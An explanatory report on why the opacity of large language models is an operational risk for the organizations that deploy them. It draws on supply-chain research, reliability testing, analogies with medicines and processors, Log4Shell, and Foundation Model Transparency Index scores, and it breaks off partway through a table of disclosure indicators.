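# Opacity of large language models as an operational risk

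## What does it mean to call a language model opaque?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Organizations use these models in software development, legal services, scientific research and office work, mostly without having trained them. Opacity is the lack of usable knowledge about a model. The developer, the organization that trains the model, may withhold a fact about it, or the fact may never have been recorded, or it may be available but make no sense to anyone who looks at it. The deployer, the organization that uses the model in its own product or work, is equally uninformed in all three cases, but different things would help in each.

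### How a model comes to be

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole word or part of one. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

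Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model. At each position, the training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next and computes a loss, −log *p*. The loss is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The software then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process on the next batch. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

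Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a program verifies as correct. Some developers also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, so part of a model's behavior can come from a different company's model.

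The Allen Institute for AI has published the quantities involved in training its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents (50 billion tokens for the smaller model, 100 billion for the larger). For the version that reasons at length before answering, post-training took three more steps: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The larger reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, and the team estimates the cost at $2.75 million. By comparison, a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the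 *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each stage has its own data and settings, so each adds information that a developer can withhold or lose.

Customers usually buy a system built around a language model rather than the model alone. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. When a deployer asks what changed last week, the change could be in any of those parts.

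### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is available to outsiders only through its provider's service. They send text in and get text back, and the weights stay with the provider. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open model also has its training data and code released. Some arrangements fall between these categories, such as closed models that customers can fine-tune through the provider's service, or complete releases whose licenses restrict use.

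The OECD's *AI openness* explains why calling all downloadable models "open source", as people often do, is misleading. The term comes from software, where the source code is more or less the whole product, and it does not fully capture what is specific to AI. Someone who has a model's weights has the finished product but may know nothing about what went into it. The distinction matters commercially because more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to figures in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. That figure counts the models on offer and does not measure how much each one is used.

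Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, and the deployer's copy stays the same until somebody replaces it. The provider of a closed model can change it for every customer at once, which is useful when the change fixes a problem. But even an open-weight release can leave out a lot. Ettinger and colleagues point out, for instance, that Alibaba released the finished Qwen 3 32B without the base model it came from.

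Greater openness lets researchers study in more detail how training changes a model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to a model, compared six open-weight base models from four developers with their final post-trained versions. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the researchers had only the base and final versions. The developers of the OLMo and Apertus models had also released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, after each stage of post-training. The researchers could therefore follow the change in these models stage by stage, and they also knew the training data.

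### Three kinds of opacity

According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016: intentional concealment, the user's technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. For a company that buys AI, illiteracy is probably the easiest of these to fix, since the company can hire someone who understands the technology. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman also identifies a form of opacity that governments and judges can address by using experts, according to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). But experts can't read records that don't exist, and missing records are common. It is therefore more useful here to separate facts that the developer withholds, facts that nobody recorded, and facts that are available but that nobody can interpret.

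A language model can be opaque because its developer withholds facts about it. The standard example is the training data of a typical closed model. The developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but keeps much of this to itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists legitimate reasons for this, including intellectual property, competition and the security of the model, but says secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow" opacity, a matter of power structures. The word fits because the developer could choose to end it. The remedy is for the developer to disclose the facts to the public (the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish), to a regulator, or privately to a customer who signs a confidentiality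 agreement.

**Unrecorded facts.** By 2025, Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model, hosted close to two million of them. Many are what *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls "lost models", whose origins, abilities and relations to other models are largely unknown. If the uploader never kept notes, neither demanding disclosure nor automatically summarizing the existing documentation can recover the missing facts. Keeping records during training helps. Without such records, researchers can try to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself, though mapping the open-weight models thoroughly would take large projects.

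Estimates of how many models are documented conflict. The standard document is the model card, a page on a model's uses, performance and risks. The *Atlas* paper reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no card, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04% have one. These figures cannot both be correct for the same collection under the same definition. The teams may have differed in what they accepted as a card, but neither figure is safe to rely on. Cards are much more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had some form of card, although the quality varied a great deal.

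A card can also be present but leave out the facts a deployer most needs. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited the structured labels on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. But a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. Only 7.7% of the models had even one "like" from a user, so a large share are presumably experiments that no business would use. An empty label also doesn't show why the information is missing. The uploader may have kept good notes and chosen not to share them, in which case the information is withheld and a deployer might get it by asking.

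**Uninterpretable facts.** A model can be opaque even when its developer withholds very little. Olmo 3's weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints are all public, and users can trace a chain of reasoning back to similar passages in the training data. But those passages don't explain how the model's 32 billion parameters turned a particular question into a particular answer. Models represent information across many parameters at once, which makes it hard to say which part is responsible for a given behavior, and current techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rest on large simplifying assumptions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that training can be opaque too, because the designers of a neural network may still not understand how it learns despite having full access to the learning process.

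More disclosure will not fix this kind of opacity, so the organization has to test the system's behavior, restrict what it may decide and keep people in a position to overrule it. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) gives an example from radiology, where a model helps doctors find lung abnormalities on X-rays, and patients get a plain-language explanation and keep the right to consult a human expert. The paper uses a simpler division than the one here, between "accidental" opacity, which can and should be reduced, and opacity that belongs to the model itself and needs to be managed. Its accidental class combines institutional secrecy with poor documentation. That grouping works for ethics but doesn't help a buyer, who can negotiate for information a vendor keeps secret but not for a document that nobody wrote. Research on interpreting models continues, so it is also less certain than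 the word "intrinsic" suggests that the uninterpretable part will remain so.

### Operational risk

The term "operational risk" comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, including how much capital they hold against losses. Its *Definitions and application*, in effect since January 2023, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition covers legal risk, including fines, punitive damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The guidelines in the committee's *Operational risk* (2026) let a bank flag which of its operational risks stem from models or information technology, so a failing language model needs no new category.

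Misuse of a model is distinct from operational risk, which concerns what an organization stands to lose when something it relies on goes wrong. When a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing repair invoice for a car that was never damaged, the chatbot does what its user wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly treats malicious use separately from malfunctions, under which it places operational failures. The two can overlap, however. If an insurer pays the false invoice, the fraud is an external event and the insurer's loss is operational under the Basel wording.

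Operational risk depends on a model's average error rate, but also on whether failures come together, how long they last before anyone notices, and what they cost. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 insurance claims a week and gets 1.9% of them wrong. If the errors come evenly, staff correct about 19 claims a week, and the insurer can budget for that. A tool that makes no errors for 51 weeks and missorts every claim in the remaining week has the same yearly average (1 in 52 is 1.9%), but it leaves the insurer with 1,000 wrong decisions at once and perhaps no staff to find them.

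Nothing in the definition makes opacity a risk by itself, and an organization can run for years on a component it does not understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that opacity makes systems unpredictable, lowers users' trust and can make using the systems negligent, all of which affects how well an organization can use them. This is a plausible argument about what may happen, not a record of losses. The paper also lists the loss of broad social acceptance, but that looks closer to reputational risk, which the Basel definition of operational risk excludes.

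### An insurer and its claims tool

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an insurer buys a tool from a software vendor. The tool reads incoming claims and sorts them into those to pay quickly, those to send to an adjuster, and those to check for fraud. For each claim, the vendor's software calls an AI laboratory's closed model, which runs on a cloud that the laboratory rents from another company. The vendor keeps an open-weight model as a fallback in case the laboratory's service fails.

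The Basel Committee writes for banks, so the insurer has to borrow its definition, but the definition fits insurance naturally. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) argue that nobody yet systematically assesses AI supply chain risks in critical applications, including insurance. The insurer's view, step by step, might look like this.

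| Step | What the insurer can see | What the insurer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's tool | The contract, the claims it sends in, the category that comes back for each | The instructions the vendor adds to each claim, any filters, the rule for switching to the fallback |
| The laboratory's closed model | The model's trade name, if the vendor gives it, and whatever the laboratory publishes | The weights, the parameter count, most facts about training data, whether the laboratory has changed the model since last month |
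| The rented cloud | Perhaps the provider's name and its public notices of outages | The machines and software that run the model, and which other suppliers depend on them |
| The open-weight fallback | If it knows the exact version: the weights, the parameter count, the license, any model card | Usually the training data, often the earlier models behind it, any changes the vendor made, whether it runs on the same cloud |

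All three kinds of opacity are present. The laboratory withholds the size of its model. The vendor's engineers may have adjusted the fallback two years ago and kept no notes. No one in the chain can fully explain why the model sent one particular claim to the fraud team.

The insurer has a contract with the vendor but not with the laboratory or the cloud company, so a clause entitling it to information can only get it what the vendor knows. The vendor can state which model version it requests, what instructions it adds and when it last used the fallback, and could provide this in a bill of materials (a structured list of a system's parts). It cannot pass on the laboratory's training data, because it has never seen it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, limited sharing of information between data providers, developers, hosts and other actors makes it difficult to tell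 which risks are most likely or most serious.

The two models also expose the insurer to different risks. The GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, a research page from Oxford's cyber security capacity center, says the risks differ significantly between organizations that train models, host ready-made ones or call someone else's service. This insurer has hardly chosen between these arrangements. Through its vendor, it depends on a called service most days and on a hosted model when something goes wrong, and it may not know which is in use.

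The insurer has years of its own settled claims, which the laboratory lacks, and its adjusters have already checked the outcomes. It can run a few thousand of these claims through the tool and count the mistakes without knowing anything about parameters or training data. The count will be accurate for the tool as it was on the day of the test.

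## Why would ignorance of a model's makeup make a system fragile?

If the insurer can count its tool's mistakes without knowing the model, anyone who thinks that opacity makes AI systems fragile has to explain what the insurer still lacks. A fragile system, for this purpose, is one whose failures surprise its operator, spread further than they should or take a long time to fix. The argument that ignorance leads to fragility has three premises and a conclusion:

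1. Running a system safely means anticipating its failures, containing those that happen anyway, and repairing what caused them.
2. Each of these tasks requires knowledge of the system's parts, or an adequate substitute for that knowledge.
3. Organizations that deploy language models often have neither.
4. Their systems will therefore sometimes fail in ways that they could not foresee and cannot trace.

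Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity, redundancy and ordinary supply chain practices that help people identify, isolate and correct failures. Modularity lets an engineer replace one part without disturbing the others, and redundancy means a spare takes over when a part fails. The paper adds that an update to a base model can carry new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge, and that the deployer may have no way to undo the update.

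*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, puts part of the argument in mathematical form. It models the supply chain as a graph, with a node for each model or dataset and an arrow from each component to anything built from it. If a component's owner can see only *m* steps up the graph, any interaction further up is hidden from that owner. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on a dataset without knowing that the dataset overlaps with the model's original training data. The finished product may then be overconfident on the overlapping material, and the company has no reason to check for it. Control is "dispersed" when a change upstream alters the product in a way that no adjustment downstream can reverse. The team compares AI components to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because different combinations of ancestors could produce the same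 behavior, so the behavior doesn't reveal which ones were used. The team also says that supply chains are not inherently harmful. They cut costs and let firms specialize, and a specialist's model is presumably more reliable than anything the insurer could have trained.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only what it manages itself. *Model Maps* (2026), which documents the ancestry of 15 model families, warns that poor visibility into these dependencies can bring unforeseen vulnerabilities and legal risks into a finished model. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu, who works in consulting, writes that most vendor checks rest on declarations and good faith, but concedes that deep audits of every vendor would be impractical. These are mostly arguments from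 the structure of AI supply chains, illustrated with hypothetical cases or single incidents, so their premises need checking.

### What a deployer needs to know

Hopkins and colleagues illustrate their argument with an imaginary group of hospitals. A voice-to-text model transcribes doctors' dictation into the patient's electronic record, and another company's model uses the record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The voice-to-text company releases an update that improves its product overall but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis estimates get worse at some hospitals, doctors respond more slowly to high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Switching to a rival sepsis model may not help, because it would use the same faulty records.

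The case shows how a company could suffer from a failure it can't trace. The sepsis company needed to know that some of the text came from a transcription model and that this model had changed on a certain date. Knowing the model's parameter count would have helped very little. The company might also have caught the problem by comparing its estimates with patients' outcomes at each hospital. "Knowledge of the parts" therefore includes some facts that are much more useful than others, and a one-line notice of a change can be more useful than a long technical report.

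Containment requires the least knowledge of a model. The insurer can require an adjuster's signature on every payment over $5,000, and that limit applies whichever model the tool uses. A fallback model is an exception. It helps only if it doesn't fail together with the main model, and the insurer can't judge that without knowing what both models depend on.

A system is harder to repair when its deployer doesn't know what it is made of. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message that points to the faulty part, whereas AI systems tend to degrade silently. In the paper's example, a system answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Within two weeks, the index of the documents, a filter on the output and the model's standing instructions all change. The answers get worse,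 but the system stays fast and reports no errors. Unless somebody recorded which version of each part produced each answer, the deployer can't tell which change was responsible. A deployer could keep such a record for its own parts without asking anyone for disclosure, so some of its ignorance is avoidable, but it depends on the provider to identify the version of the provider's model.

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that a deployer can roll back its own components but not a provider's model, because the provider offers no choice of version. This isn't true of every provider, since some let customers request a dated version, but even those customers can't roll back once the provider retires the version they need.

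An organization also does not have to anticipate, contain and repair every failure, since it can leave the causes of small, steady errors alone. The argument is strongest for failures that are rare and costly, or that affect many claims at once. Such failures are also hard to find by testing.

### Testing in place of knowledge

A deployer who tests a system well enough might not need to know what is in it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines reliability as the probability of providing the required service without failure in future use under stated conditions, which depends on the user as well as the software. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while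 removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Even a complete list of defects would therefore be a poor guide to how reliable a program is for a given user. The insurer knows its own mix of claims, and in that respect can judge the tool better than the people who trained the model.

Ruling out a rare error by testing takes many tests. Suppose the insurer worries about one serious error, such as approving a claim on a lapsed policy, and runs 3,000 settled claims through the tool without seeing it. If the tool makes this error with probability *p* on each claim, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%, because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. This is the largest error rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of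 three. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, they put the 95% upper limit on its risk at 3/*n*, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

An upper bound of 0.1% means there could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 failures in a million claims. At 1,000 claims a week, the insurer would take 19 years to process a million, but a vendor with twenty such customers would take about a year. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 claims without an error, and someone would have to check the results properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about medical trials, where "no serious adverse effects" means little unless the researchers looked thoroughly.

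Estimating a tiny failure rate precisely takes even more work than setting an upper bound on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes roughly ten million runs, which is the rate divided by the square of the standard error, 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)². This precision matters at scale because, in a million queries, a system that is 99.9% accurate fails 1,000 times and one that is 99.999% accurate fails ten times.

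The insurer's bound also holds only for the same model and the same mix of claims. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a deployer's work resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, the same model would answer about 59% correctly. A hailstorm could shift an insurer's mix of claims within a week. Related tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If the 3,000 claims came from 100 repair shops, and all claims from the same shop succeeded or failed together, the insurer would in effect have 100 independent tests and a bound of about 3%. Public benchmarks don't solve these problems, because they measure performance on other people's tasks and have flaws of their own.

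Better methods can get more information from a limited number of tests. Kim and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks, then generated about 100,000 versions of each problem for three fairly small models. The failures clustered. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by a low-effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The team used early failures to identify versions that were likely to fail, tested those more often, and gave the oversampled results less weight. For the same precision, this took up to 156 times fewer runs than testing at random. When failures cluster, a random sample may contain few of the inputs that trigger them, and a repair shop's new form could then produce hundreds of those inputs.

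In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that testing has not yet produced. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it. They estimated this probability for each test query, then used the ten riskiest queries to extrapolate how high the risk would climb as the number of queries grew. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

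These results seriously weaken the claim that deployers have no substitute for knowledge of a model's makeup, at least when they know what kind of failure they are looking for. But the mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, unlike most insurance claims, and the forecasts assume that queries after deployment resemble the test queries. The biggest gap is that test results for one version may not hold for the next. The deployer has to find out about the change, from the provider or some other way, and then test again.

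### Medicines and processors

People safely use plenty of products whose workings they don't know. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require knowledge of a drug's mechanism of action, the biological interaction that produces its effect. The paper gives the example of metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes that scientists still don't fully understand. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* found that of 361 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015, 61 had no known target (the molecule in the body on which a drug acts). Businesses everywhere also run on processors, whose manufacturers understand the designs but keep much of them secret.

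These examples show that people can use a product safely without understanding its insides. They are consistent with the second premise, though, because it allows a substitute for that understanding, and both products come with one. A processor's manufacturer publishes the chip's instructions and a list of its known errors. The chip changes little once installed, apart from occasional corrections to its internal code. A drug company tests a medicine on patients for a stated disease and dose, and research often continues after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients, a number chosen partly to meet regulatory obligations. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison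 group.

Language models have some of these safeguards, depending on the model and the contract:

| Safeguard | Medicines | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trials for the intended use | The company runs them before sale | Developers run general tests; the deployer usually has to test its own use |
| Batch control | The company checks each batch against a specification | A deployer can check that its copy of an open-weight model is unchanged; a closed model's customer relies on the provider |
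| Notice of changes | Regulators review important changes in manufacture | Depends on the provider and the contract |
| Liability | Patients can sue over harm from a defective product | Depends on the law and on contract terms, which may exclude much of it |

Open-weight models offer the best batch control. A deployer can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, to confirm that the model it runs today is the file it tested. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the hash doesn't show how the developer produced the file. Liability is the weakest point for many customers. Hopkins and colleagues warn that providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility, leaving the deployer with the reputational and regulatory risk. Large customers can influence providers, but an insurer that buys through a small vendor probably can't.

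A contract between the insurer and its vendor could close much of this gap without any public disclosure. If it fixed the model version, promised 30 days' notice of changes and assigned liability, the insurer could test each new version before relying on it. The training data would stay secret, which would preserve any protection that secrecy gives against attackers. A medicine would still have the advantage of a narrow purpose, whereas a language model accepts any text, so the insurer has to set its own limits on how the model is used.

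### Log4Shell and the limits of an inventory

Olmo 3 shows that even full disclosure doesn't make a model understandable. Serious flaws remain for years even in ordinary software, where people can read every line.

Log4j is a free, open-source component that programs use to keep logs of their activity. A flaw in it known as Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on affected machines. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. CBS News reported an official estimate that hundreds of millions of devices were exposed. The board found that Apache, the organization behind Log4j, had a well-established development process (SiliconANGLE, 2022), but users of the software still struggled to respond. One person told the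 board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend" (Lanterman, 2022), and many users were far from finished with their upgrades seven months later.

A company with an up-to-date inventory of its software could have looked up Log4j and gone straight to the affected machines. Without one, it had to search and could easily miss copies inside products it had bought. But the inventory would not have revealed the flaw in advance, because the entry for Log4j looked no more dangerous than any other, and the company would still have needed a fix to install. An inventory shortens the time between an announcement and a repair, so it helps only if somebody finds the flaw, announces it and supplies a remedy.

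The same benefit applies to the software around a language model. Cesarano and Monperrus report that early in 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from different providers, with a back door that stole passwords and access keys. A deployer with an inventory could check at once whether it had installed that version. An inventory helps less with a flaw in the model itself. Engineers usually can't fix a model's behavior by replacing a few lines of code, and the name of a base model doesn't show whether the flaw survived fine-tuning. But a vendor with an inventory would at least know which of its products to test again.

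Log4Shell is a good reason not to expect too much from documentation, but it doesn't refute the argument, which requires only that well-informed organizations fail less often or recover faster.

### Evidence that would support the argument

Showing that ignorance of a model's makeup makes a system fragile requires cases in which a deployer lacked a specific fact about the model, would have avoided or shortened a loss by knowing it, and could not have done as well through reasonable testing. Incidents in which opaque models failed would not be enough on their own, since models fail for many reasons and all models are opaque to some degree.

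Updates to closed models offer a fairly clean way to test the effect of ignorance. Suppose a provider announces a change in advance to only some of its customers, and the two groups have similar products and test them equally well. If the customers with notice repair broken features in days and the others take weeks, the lack of notice probably caused the delay. A comparison between users of open and closed models would be harder to interpret, because companies that run their own models probably also employ more engineers.

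The results could also count against the argument by showing that deployers who know a model's training data, size and ancestry recover no faster than those who have only good tests and a promise of notice. Ignorance of the model's makeup would then do little harm by itself, and money spent on disclosure would be better spent on testing and contracts. An insurer could begin to find out by logging when each serious failure started, when someone noticed it, when the vendor fixed it, and which piece of information led to the fix.

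## How much do developers disclose, and what must they disclose?

A deployer can learn about a model from what its developer publishes, from a contract, or through legal rights to information. The best measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has produced three times. The average score out of 100 was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of that edition.

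### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a question about what a company has made public, and the answer earns one point or none. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (mainly data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage policies and incident reports. One indicator covers the name of the developer's web crawler and how website owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI this point because the company names its crawler, GPTBot, and explains how to keep it out. It was the only point OpenAI earned from the twelve indicators on data acquisition.

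For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six more from public sources. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company was willing to put in.

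Published facts can also be hard to find. For the six companies that filed no report, the researchers searched for information themselves and also ran a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on eight. An engineer at a small vendor with only an afternoon to search would presumably find less than either.

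The index has some limits as a guide for deployers. Companies earn points for disclosing information without having to prove that it is accurate. They can earn some points by stating that they lack a fact and naming the party that has it. The index also excludes anything a company tells its customers in confidence, so a large customer may know more than a low score suggests. Stanford's AI centers have partnerships with some of the companies, including Google and IBM, and one author joined Google in October 2025. The team declares these links and states that they did not affect the scores.

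### The 2025 scores

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The table also shows who prepared each company's report, based on Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report | Flagship model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | Open |
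| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team | Closed |
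| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team | Closed |

(Wan and colleagues give a second, lower figure for Anthropic and for Meta in one passage. The figures in the table are the ones that produce the published average.)

IBM pulls the average up. The middle company of the thirteen is OpenAI, with 35.

Companies disclose least about what goes into their models. On average, they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, and the median was 6. IBM earned all 34, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three. Only five companies disclosed how much training data they used. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Only IBM and Writer published what their models cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B at $10 million, including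 $4 million for data processing.

IBM has shown that a company can publish nearly all of this and still sell models, but other companies might lose more by doing so. Granite 3 8B is a small model, and its recipe is probably worth less to a competitor than the recipe for a leading one. Wan and colleagues note that companies are most opaque about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computing power to train.

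Companies that release their models' weights do not necessarily disclose much else. Among those that do release them, IBM and AI21 Labs average about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, average about 30. Disclosure seems to depend more on who a company's customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risks. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One company that refused to take part argued that this sort of transparency is inappropriate for a business that sells to enterprises.

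### Did disclosure really fall?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition. The score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the questions and the set of companies had changed, and fewer companies had filed reports.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after pretraining. Some became easier, such as the one that now asks for a developer's five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, so the net effect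 cannot be quantified.

Much of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher. Their average fall, calculated from the table above, was 5 or 6 points. Most of the rest of the drop comes from companies joining and leaving. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and the published averages imply that the five developers who dropped out had averaged more than 60.

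Six companies have been in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their average score was about 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, despite falling about 10 points from 2024. Their order has nearly reversed. In 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta's Llama 2 came first and Amazon's Titan Text last. By 2025, Meta had the lowest score of the six, and Amazon had overtaken both Meta and OpenAI. But comparing with 2023 makes the later scores look better than they should, because the index team compiled all the information for the first edition itself.

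Companies that file a report disclose much more than those that don't. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team approached filed one, and each disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 only 7 of 23 filed. Those seven scored 54 on average, while the six companies whose reports the team had to write scored 25. Part of the gap exists because outsiders can't report what a company has never published. But the companies that filed no report also did worse on six indicators where the team could check for something inherently public, such as a change log or downloadable weights (3.5 points on average, against 4.6), so they were probably more secretive to begin with.

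Better evidence of a decline comes from facts that a company disclosed in one edition and left out of the next. Wan and colleagues name several:

- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens), the computing power it used for training, and its energy use and carbon emissions. It no longer does.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and described how it detects and punishes misuse. In 2025 it did not name a provider, and its documentation for the o3 model had much less on enforcement.
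- Amazon had promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. It publishes no versioning protocol for the newer Nova models, although its Bedrock service labels each model with a lifecycle stage.
- Meta had disclosed both the type and the number of processors it trained on, and now discloses the type and the total hours. It released no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing the stages and objectives of training.
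- Mistral's flagship went from open weights to closed.

These examples vary in importance. Mistral chose to sell a different kind of product, which is as much a commercial decision as a decision about disclosure. An insurer would have little use for Meta's processor count. The Amazon case matters more to deployers, who need notice of a new version to test it. The examples don't show how common such reversals are. Disclosure by the companies in both editions probably fell, but by much less than 17 points, and OpenAI, Meta and Mistral account for most of the loss.

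### The facts a deployer most needs

An insurer has little use for an organization chart of the laboratory's research teams, which is worth as many points as a change log. Six indicators bear more directly on whether a deployer can anticipate a failure or trace it:

| Indicator | What a company has to disclose | Companies that do, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model properties | Size, architecture, components, types of input and output | 6 |
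| Model dependencies | Which models this one derives from | 7 |
| Train-test overlap | How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |
| Versioning protocol | How the company labels and retires versions | 7 |
| Change log | A record of changes to the model | 13 |
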